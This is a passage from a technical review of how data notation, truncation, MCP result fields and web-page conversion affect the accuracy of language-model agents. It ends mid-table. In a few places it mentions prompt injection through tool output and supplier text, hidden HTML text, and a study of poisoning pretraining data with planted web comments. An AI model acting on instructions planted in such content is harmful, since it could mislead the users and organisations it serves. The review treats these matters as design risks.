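Results were worse when the models also had to write their tool calls in the new notation. On tasks that required several calls at once, accuracy fell almost to zero for most combinations of model and notation. When the software could not parse a call, the model went through another round of reasoning, which cancelled out the token savings. Qwen3-32B used 8% to 11% more tokens than with JSON in three of its four combinations of notation and reasoning mode.

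McMillan's figures of −7.7 and +2.7 points measure the difference between searching the files and having the whole description in the prompt, but Kutschka and Geiger cite them as effects of format.

### Tables as text and as images

For tables with merged cells and grouped headers, the notations differ in what they can express, so a larger effect would be plausible. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, tested this on tables from telecommunications standards. They wrote 500 multiple-choice questions and gave each model the relevant table in HTML, JSON or Markdown, or as an image. Each model answered every question 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted:

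| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% | – |
| Gemma 27B | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 85.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | – |
| Average tokens per table | 1,224 | 893 | 707 | 11,607 |

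Ezzakri and colleagues call HTML the strongest single format, and it came first for five of the seven models, by 0.2 to 2 points. But for a model that scores 85% on 500 separate questions, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.7 points between the best and worst of three formats. Only Gemma's gap was larger. Markdown needed 42% fewer tokens than HTML, so it was the better trade-off for most of these models. Putting the same table into the prompt twice, in JSON and in Markdown, raised the smallest model's score by 5.2 points, but the stronger models gained little from such combinations.

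*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compares HTML with a form of Markdown for grouped headers, using 11 agents that answered questions over a large collection of documents. HTML gave more correct answers for seven of the 11. If the two formats were equally likely to win, HTML would win at least seven times in 27% of such comparisons. The GPT models and both Gemini Pro variants did at least as well with HTML, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. The ranking of formats also depends on the tables. Kim and colleagues compared six formats on tables they had generated, and found that the order changed with the characteristics of the data when they moved to a second benchmark, HiTab.

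*Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a tool for styling prompts, reports a much larger effect. Changing the style made some models more than nine times as accurate on questions about tables. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, such a model must have scored about 11% or less with its worst style. The ninefold gain is therefore better evidence of how badly one style failed than of how much a developer could improve on an ordinary table.

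Images did poorly on the telecommunications tables, and low resolution was not obviously the reason, since each image took over 11,000 tokens. Newer vision models do better. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, Alonso and Lapata (2026) tested seven of them on financial documents in which tables and text alternate. They kept the text as text, rendered only the tables as images, and limited each image to between 64 and about 1,000 tokens. On the shorter documents, Qwen 3.5-9B was as accurate with images as with HTML at 1,024 tokens per table, as was Gemma 4 26B at about 512. Both used fewer input tokens with images than with HTML.

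With less than that, accuracy generally fell. The models misread figures and reasoned longer about the ones they could not make out, which used up some of the tokens saved. Even at 64 tokens per table, however, they could often tell which tables a question required. Alonso and Lapata therefore had the model first pick tables from tiny images, then read only those at full resolution. On documents that typically had 80 tables, this method used 41% fewer tokens than showing every table at full resolution and raised accuracy by 5 points.

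### Long prompts

Most of these tests used short prompts or let an agent pick out the parts it needed. Eliav varied both format and length in a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. His benchmark, VeyraBench, consists of facts about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. He wrote the facts as Markdown lists, plain lines, flowing prose or small tables, and asked five models to recall single facts from texts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens.

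Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98% to 100% of the recall questions correctly in every format. Beyond that, the formats separated in some cases:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
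| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times. If each format had a separate set of 20 questions and a true accuracy of 85%, chance would produce a gap of about 16 points between the best and worst of four formats. The formats shared the same questions, which lowers that figure, but Gemini's gaps of 5 and 6.7 points are still weak evidence that format matters. Claude Haiku's 48.4-point gap is far too large to be chance. It comes from one format, plain text, which was the best format for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens.

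Some of these gaps arise because a model does not answer the question. At 512,000 tokens with Markdown, three quarters of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers were statements that it had insufficient information. None of the models invented an answer when Eliav asked for a fact that the text did not contain.

In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. At 80 rules, almost no essay satisfied all of them, whatever the format. Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text in the share of rules obeyed, and Qwen 35B scored 4.8 points lower with Markdown at 160 rules. Gemini Flash, however, scored 18.1 points lower with prose than with plain text at 40 rules, and often returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. For four of the five models, moving the rules between the system prompt and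 the user's message affected results more than changing the format did, though which placement worked better varied.

### Why a format might matter

One explanation is that models have seen vast amounts of JSON and HTML in training but very little TOON. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) offers a controlled test of the effect of training, but only for a small Qwen model with a trained add-on that supplies information about table structure. Switching the tables to another format after training lowered accuracy. Training the add-on on the new format restored most of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference between Markdown and CSV was modest. For this system, whether the format matched the one used in training mattered more than which format it was.

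McMillan saw signs that familiarity with a format affected how the agents searched. His TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML ones, but the models used 38% more tokens with them on average. Some models searched for patterns from familiar notations, such as SQL's CREATE TABLE, before they found the right one. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches with TOON, compared with three with YAML. McMillan describes his TOON as a custom format. It uses keywords such as TABLE and COL that are not in Schopplich's specification, so it may have been less familiar to the models than standard TOON.

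Reasoning before answering may compensate for an unfamiliar notation, but not always. In Kutschka and Geiger's tests, Qwen3-32B was as accurate with TOON as with JSON when its reasoning mode was on, and its TOON accuracy was 8 points lower with the mode off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which also reasons, lost 10 points of accuracy with TRON.

A model's familiarity with a format does not fully explain its accuracy. JSON is among the best-known notations, yet in McMillan's test it did no better on average than his custom TOON, and Mistral became more accurate with two new notations on one benchmark. Ezzakri and colleagues suggest that Llama models do better with Markdown because of their training data, but they did not inspect that data, and Markdown's advantage in their results is less than a point. McMillan's two Llama 4 models also did best with Markdown, by 8 and 11 points over the next format,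 which makes the explanation more plausible.

A second explanation is the distance between a label and its value. In a CSV file of 1,000 accounts, the word "balance" appears thousands of tokens before the last balance, while JSON repeats it in every record. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) compares JSON with LaTeX and Markdown and finds JSON slightly ahead overall. JSON helped with single-value lookups but hurt calculations that went through several rows in order, where the repeated names may get in the way. The supporting evidence is a correlation based on attention, the weights a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, so it cannot show that distance caused the difference.

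Other results give this explanation little support. In the TOON project's benchmark, models looked up single values almost perfectly in every notation. In the TeleTables comparison, JSON was not the best format for any of the seven models, but the tables were about 1,000 tokens long, so no value was very far from its header. A better test would use a single notation and repeat the header row every 50 records.

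Length is the third possible explanation, since VeyraBench shows format differences only in long prompts. Markdown, prose and tables took 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text, which could explain why plain text did best with Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens. But Claude Haiku did worst with plain text, even though it was the shortest version, at about 94,000 tokens against 128,000 for the tables. Label distance can't explain that collapse either, because all four versions kept each attribute's name next to its value. Plain text lacked the headings that separate entries, and a model may need them in a long list of similar entries.

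Eliav argues that the accuracy gap between formats grows as a model approaches its own effective limit, rather than with the token count itself. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash both have advertised context windows of a million tokens, but only Claude Sonnet 5's gap grew much between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. However, his argument is nearly circular, because he infers the effective limit from the same fall in accuracy that he uses it to explain.

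### How much comes from the scoring

Some measured sensitivity may come only from the way a program marks the answers. A benchmark can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options (log-probability scoring), or by extracting the choice from an answer the model writes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applies both methods to a cybersecurity benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log probability and 45.7% by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively. Either model can therefore lead by more than 25 points, depending on the method.

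On a different benchmark in the same audit, the marking program reads only the final answer line, so a model that gave the right answer anywhere else got no credit. Changing the style of the prompt, such as by adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, shifted the scores of ten models by up to 40 points, with a median of 7.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the variation to log-probability scoring and to rigid matching that rejects correct answers if they are worded differently. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a related result from 140,000 answers by four models, which had to reply in five output formats. Differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could parse the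 reply.

GPT-4o's result with the question mark may be a case of this. The model scored 33% with the question mark but otherwise reaches 79%, and guessing would earn 25% on questions with four options. A question mark seems unlikely to remove that much of what the model knows, so the model may have replied in a form that the marking program did not expect. However, Su and colleagues found that good separators raised the models' attention to the relevant parts of the examples on a dictionary-lookup task, so the marking is probably not the whole cause.

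The argument only partly applies to data formats. Hua and colleagues varied the wording and templates of prompts, not the notation of the data in them. McMillan judged queries by the rows they returned, so phrasing a query differently did not lower a model's score, yet Llama 4 Maverick still had a gap of 20 points between formats. Claude Haiku's failures on plain text are also hard to attribute to phrasing, because the questions were the same in all four formats and asked for a single name or number.

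Whether a parsing failure counts as a real error depends on who or what receives the answer. If the assistant writes "€1,240.50" where the test expects 1240.5, a bookkeeper will understand it, but a payment program that accepts only bare numbers will reject it. A developer comparing formats for the accounts tool should therefore be as strict about how answers are written as the person or program that will use them.

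## Tool outputs: selecting, cutting and wrapping

An agent framework is the software that runs a model in a loop, executes its tool calls and adds the results to the next prompt. Suppose someone in the accounts department asks how much the company owes on all its unpaid invoices, and the accounts tool's query matches 500 rows. The tool and the framework can change those rows in several ways before the model's next turn:

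| Step | Example with the 500 invoices | What the model no longer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Choose fields | Keep the invoice number, total and due date | Part payments and notes |
| Paginate | Return the first 100 rows and a way to request more | The other 400, unless it asks |
| Truncate | Cut the text after 30,000 characters | Everything after the cut |
| Summarize | Have another model describe the rows in a paragraph | Most individual figures |
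| Convert errors | Write a database failure as a sentence | Details the sentence omits |
| Wrap | Put the resulting string in a tool message | Data types outside the string |

Frameworks set different limits on the length of tool output. SWE-agent, a framework for coding agents, cuts it at 100,000 characters by default, or roughly 25,000 tokens, according to *TurnCost* (2026). Invoice 00417 took about 150 characters as JSON, so 500 similar records would take about 75,000 characters and fit within that limit. A limit of 30,000 characters would remove about 300 of them.

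### Typed data and plain text

Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the application calls them. Under the version of July 2026, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, a result for one invoice could look like this:

```
{"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "{\"invoice_no\": \"00417\", \"owing\": 1240.5}"}],
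 "structuredContent": {"invoice_no": "00417", "owing": 1240.5},
 "isError": false}
```

The `content` field holds a list of blocks, which can be text, images, audio, links to resources or the resources themselves. The amount is part of a string in the text block above, but a number in `structuredContent`, which can hold any JSON value. The tool's definition can include an output schema that describes the fields and types in `structuredContent`. The server must follow the schema, and the client should check that it did. The invoice appears twice because the protocol recommends a text copy for clients that do not read the structured field.

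The client then has to convert this result into the model provider's format. For Claude models, Anthropic accepts a result block with the id of the call, an error flag and the content, which can be a string or a list of text, image, document and search-result blocks. No block type holds JSON values, so the framework must write the invoice as text. Amazon's Bedrock service does have a JSON type, according to AWS's *ToolResultContentBlock*, but the JSON must still be converted to tokens for the model.

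MCP leaves open which of the two fields the client should pass on. *Structured Content vs Content*, a developer's survey from June 2026, compares the source code of 19 open-source clients:

| What the client sends to the model | Clients |
|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 |
| `structuredContent` if present, without the text | 4 |
| Both, so that duplicated data appears twice | 4 |
| Both if both are present, otherwise whichever has data | 1 |

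In the companion *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, 18 of 22 servers sent only text. Another declared output schemas in its code but removed them before they reached the client.

When a server puts different data in the text and structured fields, the model may not see all of it. *MCP server*, a bug report about GitLab's command-line tool, describes a result with a list of proposed code changes in the text field and only page information in the structured field. Claude Code used the structured field, so the list was lost. The code editor Cursor had the opposite fault and didn't pass the structured data to the model. Beno (2026), in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, put a different random marker in each field and asked the model which markers it could see. When only the structured field had data, three models reported nothing, although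 Cursor displayed the data to the user. Cursor's support staff confirmed the fault and advised server developers to include a text copy.

### Silent truncation

Suppose the framework passes on the first 100 of the 500 invoices in this form:

```
Found 100 unpaid invoices:
[100 records]
```

The model adds up the amounts and reports that the company owes €95,000 on 100 invoices. The company actually owes €600,000 on 500. The model's arithmetic is correct, but nothing in its prompt shows that the list of invoices is incomplete.

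Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found the same fault in a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772, but the tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". He then gave three models the same tool results in two wordings, one incomplete and one that stated the missing facts. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main results come from 32 cases, eight for each kind of omission, which every model answered five times:

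| What the wording left out | Answers with a false or unsupported claim | With clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| That the tool had searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| That the list was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The 62% would have been higher under a stricter rule. Jeffries counted only claims about the whole archive as errors and accepted "the search returned 20 documents" as true, though a user could easily misread that statement too.

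A second model that checks the answer against the tool output is misled by the same omissions. Jeffries wrote one false answer for each of 40 cases, the 32 above and eight from trial runs, and asked three models whether the tool output supported it. Thirty of the answers concerned the first three kinds of omission. All three models accepted all 30 when the tool output used the incomplete wording and rejected all 30 when it used the clear wording.

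These figures don't show how often agents make such errors in practice. Jeffries chose cases in which the tool was known to mislead, all from one system, and the models could not call another tool to investigate. The clear wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the added facts may not account for all of the improvement.

For the invoice question, the tool output would need to contain something like this:

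```
Showing 100 of 500 unpaid invoices, earliest due date first. 400 are not listed.
Total still owing on all 500: EUR 600,000.00.
For the next 100, call this tool again with page=2.
[100 records]
```

The two counts let the model see that the list is incomplete. Because the list is sorted by due date, the model can also see that multiplying €95,000 by five to get €475,000 would be unreliable, since the invoices due first may be smaller than the rest. With the total, it can answer the question without the other 400 rows.

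The framework can't add these facts if the tool discards them. In Jeffries's system, the code that wrote the output received only the fetched documents, not the number of matches. A tool author therefore has to run a separate count, or fetch 101 rows and report "more than 100" if the last one exists. The notice should come before the records, since a framework that later cuts the end of the text would otherwise remove it. A plain sentence is also easier for the model to use than a bare row count. None of the small models in the TOON project's test detected that a table had fewer rows than its header declared, which would have required counting the rows.

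Telling the model what to do next also seems to help. *TurnCost* covers 56,164 tool outputs from 600 runs of coding agents, of which the framework had truncated 518. When the truncation notice included a remedy, such as a narrower search, the agent's next action narrowed the search 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a bare notice. However, only 50 notices were bare, and they may have come from different situations, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites less encouraging work by Petrova and colleagues, in which agents rarely requested the rest of an overlong response, so offering more pages is a poor substitute for giving a correct total.

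Clear wording did little to stop the models from confusing identifiers. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and almost every document number was also a valid scan number for something else. The models kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers even when the output labelled them as documents. Jeffries concludes that the software has to check the identifier's type, for example by rejecting a document number in a field for scans.

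Some data disappears before the framework receives it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, and lists missing data or fields as the most frequent problem, with 38 occurrences. Many of the underlying services returned valid responses that covered only part of their data. To find such losses, a developer has to record the length of each result before and after every cut. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that failed because it lacked such records. It compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes, but the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether either limit had ever applied.

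### Errors and empty results

If the accounts tool's login has expired and the tool returns an empty list, the model may report that the company owes nothing. MCP has two ways to report failures. A protocol error means the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. An execution error means the tool received the request but could not complete it, and the error arrives as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The client should give execution errors to the model, which can often correct its arguments and try again. It may withhold protocol errors, which the model is less likely to fix.

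A successful tool call can also return no output, for example when a program deletes a file. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends replacing the empty string with a message such as "(completed with no output)" so the model does not mistake success for failure.

The wording of an error message affects whether the agent recovers. When a login expires, many MCP servers return a message that says to run a terminal command, which an agent can't do if it can only call the server's tools. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports that agents recovered from expired logins 45% of the time with such a message and 84% of the time when the message named the server's login tool. GPT-6 Astra stopped in almost every expired-login trial, apparently because newer models give written instructions more weight. The better message works because the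 model follows an instruction in a tool's output, which is the same behaviour that prompt injection exploits.

### Reading the result or writing code

A model can answer incorrectly even when it receives the complete tool output. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON responses from six real web services, such as hotel booking and company filings. The average response length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters across the services. The questions asked for a single value (extraction), all entries that met a condition (filtering), or a count, sum or similar calculation (aggregation).

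Each model either answered directly or wrote a Python program that extracted the answer from the JSON. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers when the prompt also contained a schema of the response:

| Model and method | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 90.5% | 41.9% | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, code | 79.7% | 60.7% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
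| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 95.7% | 44.7% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, code | 78.8% | 64.2% | 78.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 93.6% | 39.8% | 50.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, code | 76.7% | 74.6% | 84.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b, direct | 31.6% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 28.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b, code | 86.4% | 67.5% | 96.6% | 83.2% |

Writing code scored higher overall than answering directly for 14 of the 15 models with the schema and for 12 without it. Code helped with filtering and aggregation, but the first three models did better at extraction when they answered directly. Extraction means looking up one value, which requires no calculation, and a program can still fail by assuming the wrong data type or following the wrong path through the JSON.

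GPT-oss-120b's zero probably reflects the scoring more than the model's ability to filter. Exact matching rejected answers with extra text, and the models could write at most 1,000 tokens. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, averaged 1,044 characters per answer on about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged six characters. GPT-4o's results are more reliable because it made fewer formatting errors. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the smaller current models in the TOON benchmark showed the same contrast: they looked up values almost perfectly but made many errors in totals.

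Kate and colleagues also found that as the response grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. At 80,000 tokens, they moved the record with the answer through eight positions. Models did better when it was near the end, and its position changed accuracy by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large. A tool that sorts invoices by date can therefore make some invoices easier to find than others, at least for models as sensitive to position as Mistral-large.

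Many errors came from the structure of the JSON. One hotel service had three similar fields for a room's name, each with a different value. In another case, the model was asked where flight 1406 landed and answered Stockholm, the destination of the whole journey, instead of Helsinki, where that leg ended. Both cities appeared under the same field name, with Stockholm one level higher.

### Tool definitions

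Tool definitions, including their argument schemas, are formatted data too. With Claude models, the developer sends the definitions in a separate part of the request, as Anthropic's *Define tools* explains, and the provider's software writes them into the prompt. A mistake at that stage can make a tool unusable even if its original definition is correct.

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made several such mistakes while training six open models, which it describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It wanted the models to learn what a tool does without depending on one notation, so it wrote the definitions in JSON, XML and Markdown. The programs that produced the compact versions, known as renderers, omitted or distorted some of the information. In one airline-reservation tool, the passenger argument referred to a definition stored elsewhere in the schema. In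 simplified form, the original was

```
{"passenger": {"$ref": "#/$defs/Passenger"},
 "$defs": {"Passenger": {"name": "string", "dob": "string"}}}
```

and the compact version amounted to

```
passenger: Passenger
```

The prompt showed that the tool required a passenger but not which fields a passenger had, so the model sometimes guessed `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, and the tool rejected the call. Fixing this bug raised single-turn accuracy on BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, from 74.65% to 76.98% in one evaluation run, averaged over six combinations of notations. The gain of 2.33 points came from restoring missing information, so it should not count as an effect of notation. Studies that compare notations for tool definitions can easily confuse these two effects if a renderer drops information.

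In the K2 Team's data, tool definitions took 18.5% fewer tokens in Markdown than in JSON, and 15.2% fewer in XML. Markdown reduced the token count by up to about 48% for small tools, because punctuation makes up more of a short JSON definition, but by only about 7% for tools of over 1,000 tokens. The team chose Markdown as the default, but had to write what it calls a small compiler to handle references, types and literal values. Such compilers now have to handle more cases, because the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (2026) allows any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard in a tool's definition.

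Sending fewer tool definitions also saves tokens. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) describes a system that first shows the model only tool names and short descriptions, then adds the full schema of the tool the model selects. This avoids sending hundreds of unused schemas, but if two tools differ only in their arguments, the model has to choose between them without seeing the difference.

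### Full results, reduced views and files

The same choice arises for tool results. Sending all 500 invoices gives the model every field it could need, but uses nearly 19,000 tokens if a token is about four characters. Current models can fit that much text, but they would still have to do 500 subtractions and add up the results.

A reduced view works well if it keeps the right data. Kate and colleagues tested the ideal case by using the code for the correct answers to select the relevant parts of each response. This cut the average length from 60,968 characters to 5,056 and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Those gains are an upper limit, because in real use the correct answer isn't known in advance. A tool's author may drop a field that a later question needs, such as the part payment, but can reduce this risk by letting the model specify the fields, filters and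 calculations in the call.

Summarizing older results carries a similar risk. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports tests of compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation when it grows too long. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.3% without compaction and 78.2% to 79.3% with it, even with limits of only 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The condensed history evidently kept most of what mattered for those tasks, but an auditor who later asks about one of the 500 invoices needs the original record.

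The framework can also save the full result to a file and give the model a short preview and the file's location. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, the framework does this for results over 100,000 characters. The model can then search the file or write a program to process it. For the unpaid invoices, the calculation takes one line:

```
sum(row["total"] - row["paid"] for row in rows)
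```

The program processes all 500 rows, and only the sum has to enter the prompt. Typed data is also most useful when a program processes it. If one payment is null, the program stops with an error, whereas a model reading the table might silently treat it as zero. Two of the clients in the June survey, goose and Codex, let code that the model writes read the structured field, although goose normally sends the model only the text.

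To write a correct program, however, the model has to know what the data looks like. Kate and colleagues compared prompts containing the full response, a shortened version that kept one element of each list, or only the schema. Accuracy was highest with the full response and lowest with the schema alone. A schema can specify that a price is a string, for example, but not that every price begins with "USD". Their main comparison of code and direct answers also kept the full response in the prompt, so it is stronger evidence for writing code than for leaving the data out.

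Agents don't always use files well. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* cites a study in which delivering search results as files lowered accuracy for nine of ten combinations of framework and model. The files also need protection, because they can contain passwords that the framework would have removed from the prompt. Code written by a model should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the code can do.

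The same approach can replace most tool definitions. In the Code Mode pattern described by Anthropic and Cloudflare, the model receives a single tool for running code and calls other services from the programs it writes. *TSCG* (2026) reports that this cuts definition tokens by 98% to 99%. The pattern works only for services that a program can call.

Keeping the invoices outside the prompt also keeps out the notes suppliers typed into them, so those notes cannot act as instructions. But if someone asks why an invoice is late, the model's program will probably have to print the note, which puts the supplier's text in the prompt.

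## Web pages and invisible characters

A supplier can put text into the accounts database only through an invoicing form. On its own website it controls the whole page, including the parts that visitors don't see. Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant what Hallam Paper charges for delivery, and the assistant has a tool that opens web pages. The tool fetches this source, written in HTML:

```
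<head><meta name="description" content="Office paper and card"></head>
<nav><a href="/shop">Shop</a> <a href="/contact">Contact</a></nav>
<!-- Check these charges in January -->
<h1>Delivery</h1>
<table>
  <tr><th>Order</th><th>Charge</th></tr>
  <tr><td>Under €200</td><td>€12</td></tr>
  <tr><td>€200 or more</td><td>Free</td></tr>
</table>
<p style="display:none">Islands: €25 on every order.</p>
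<img src="map.png" alt="Map: we deliver in Ireland only">
<p>Our <a href="/terms">terms</a> apply.</p>
<p id="notice"></p>
<script src="notice.js"></script>
```

A browser turns this into a menu, a heading, a table, a map and a line about the terms. The script fills the empty paragraph with a notice about holiday closures. The paragraph about islands stays hidden until the visitor clicks the map.

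### From page source to prompt text

The tool author must first decide whether the tool runs the page's scripts. A plain download is quick but lacks the closure notice. A headless browser, which a program controls without opening a window, loads the page as a visitor's browser would, but this takes time, and some pages take longer than others. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of attacks on real web pages, allows each page 30 seconds.

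The tool then converts the page to text. The result depends on whether the converter works from the source or from the page that the browser has finished drawing:

| Part of the page | Raw source | Markdown made from the source | Visible text from a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery table | With all its tags | As a table | Words only |
| Address of the terms page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of the map | Yes | Yes | No |
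| Paragraph about islands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comment about January | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Description in the page's metadata | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Closure notice | No | No | Yes |

None of the three versions contains everything. The Markdown version includes the hidden paragraph because most converters don't apply the page styles that would hide it in a browser. The browser's version can also include hidden text, because the usual function for visible text leaves out elements that the styles switch off but keeps transparent letters and white letters on a white background.

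In plain text, the table may become "Order Charge Under €200 €12 €200 or more Free". A model can probably still match each charge to its order, but that would be much harder with ten columns.

Many tools also try to remove boilerplate, such as menus, advertisements and footers. Common extractors such as Trafilatura do this with hand-written rules, such as looking for dense blocks of text. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, tested Trafilatura on 7,887 annotated web pages. On a scale where 1 means a perfect copy, it scored 0.61 for formulas and 0.13 for blocks of program code, which often lose their indentation. Their own extractor, which uses a small language model to label each block as main content or not, scored 0.94 for formulas and 0.91 for code. It can't invent text, since it only selects existing blocks, but it can drop the wrong one. The same team built the extractor and the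 benchmark, so an independent test might show a smaller gap.

Some filters are much stricter. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a page reader that removes navigation bars, footers, sidebars and scripts, then all links and images, and finally every text fragment of fewer than ten words. They removed links because long web addresses break into many tokens. This reader would return nothing from the Hallam Paper page, because the whole delivery table has nine words and every other piece of text is shorter. The model might then conclude that Hallam Paper doesn't publish its charges.

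In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the agent needed to know which colours are opposite each other on a Rubik's Cube, and found the answer on Wikipedia in a 20-word sentence. A list of the three colour pairs would have fallen below the limit, so whether the filter keeps an answer can depend on how the page is written. Removing links also prevents the agent from following them, so it can open only the addresses that its search tool returns. Even so, taking away the page reader lowered the agent's score on GAIA, a benchmark of difficult research questions, from 0.51 to 0.43. Zeng and colleagues did not measure how many answers the filter removed.

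A page can still be unsafe after its boilerplate is removed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulates an attacker who writes in the comment sections under articles, where any reader can post. After extraction with Resiliparse, another common tool, 71.9% of the planted comments were still in the text. The comments were visible, so a filter for hidden text would not have caught them either.

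### HTML, Markdown and plain text compared

*HtmlRAG* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2024) makes the early case for keeping HTML. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The web pages it used averaged more than 80,000 tokens, over 90% of which were styles, scripts, comments and similar material. Its cleaning step deletes this material, shortens the tags' attributes, removes empty tags and merges tags that only wrap one another, leaving about 6% of the original length.

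They then gave Llama 3.1 70B the same search results in four forms, with room for 128,000 tokens. The scores are the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, on five sets of 400 questions:

| Format | ASQA | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA | MuSiQue | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 44.0 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 81.5 | 3.3 | – |
| Plain text | 59.8 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 8.8 | 96.7% |
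| Markdown | 56.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 92.0 | 8.3 | 90.3% |
| Cleaned HTML | 58.8 | 42.3 | 58.0 | 95.0 | 10.8 | 94.1% |

Raw HTML did badly, probably because the answer was often missing from the prompt rather than because the tags confused the model. At 80,000 tokens each, only one or two pages fit. Cleaned HTML and plain text scored about the same. Cleaned HTML was ahead on three of these five scores and on five of the ten that Tan and colleagues report, and a two-point lead is only eight questions.

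Their stronger results come from a shorter prompt of 4,000 tokens, for which they had to prune the pages. They divided each page into blocks and deleted those least related to the question, using an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that a program can measure their similarity. A second model, trained for the purpose, then chose among smaller blocks. After both steps, HTML beat plain-text passages on most measures. Without the second step, HTML scored 62.0% on ASQA, while plain-text passages chosen with the same embedding model scored 68.0%. The advantage therefore seems to come more from better selection than from the HTML.

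A newer test changed only the format. Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoPhishAgent*, describe an agent that identifies phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They gave it the text of each page in three forms and left everything else the same:

| Format | Accuracy | Phishing pages caught | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 96.4% | 91.1% | 6,590 |
| Markdown | 96.6% | 91.4% | 3,873 |
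| Plain text | 95.9% | 86.8% | 3,312 |

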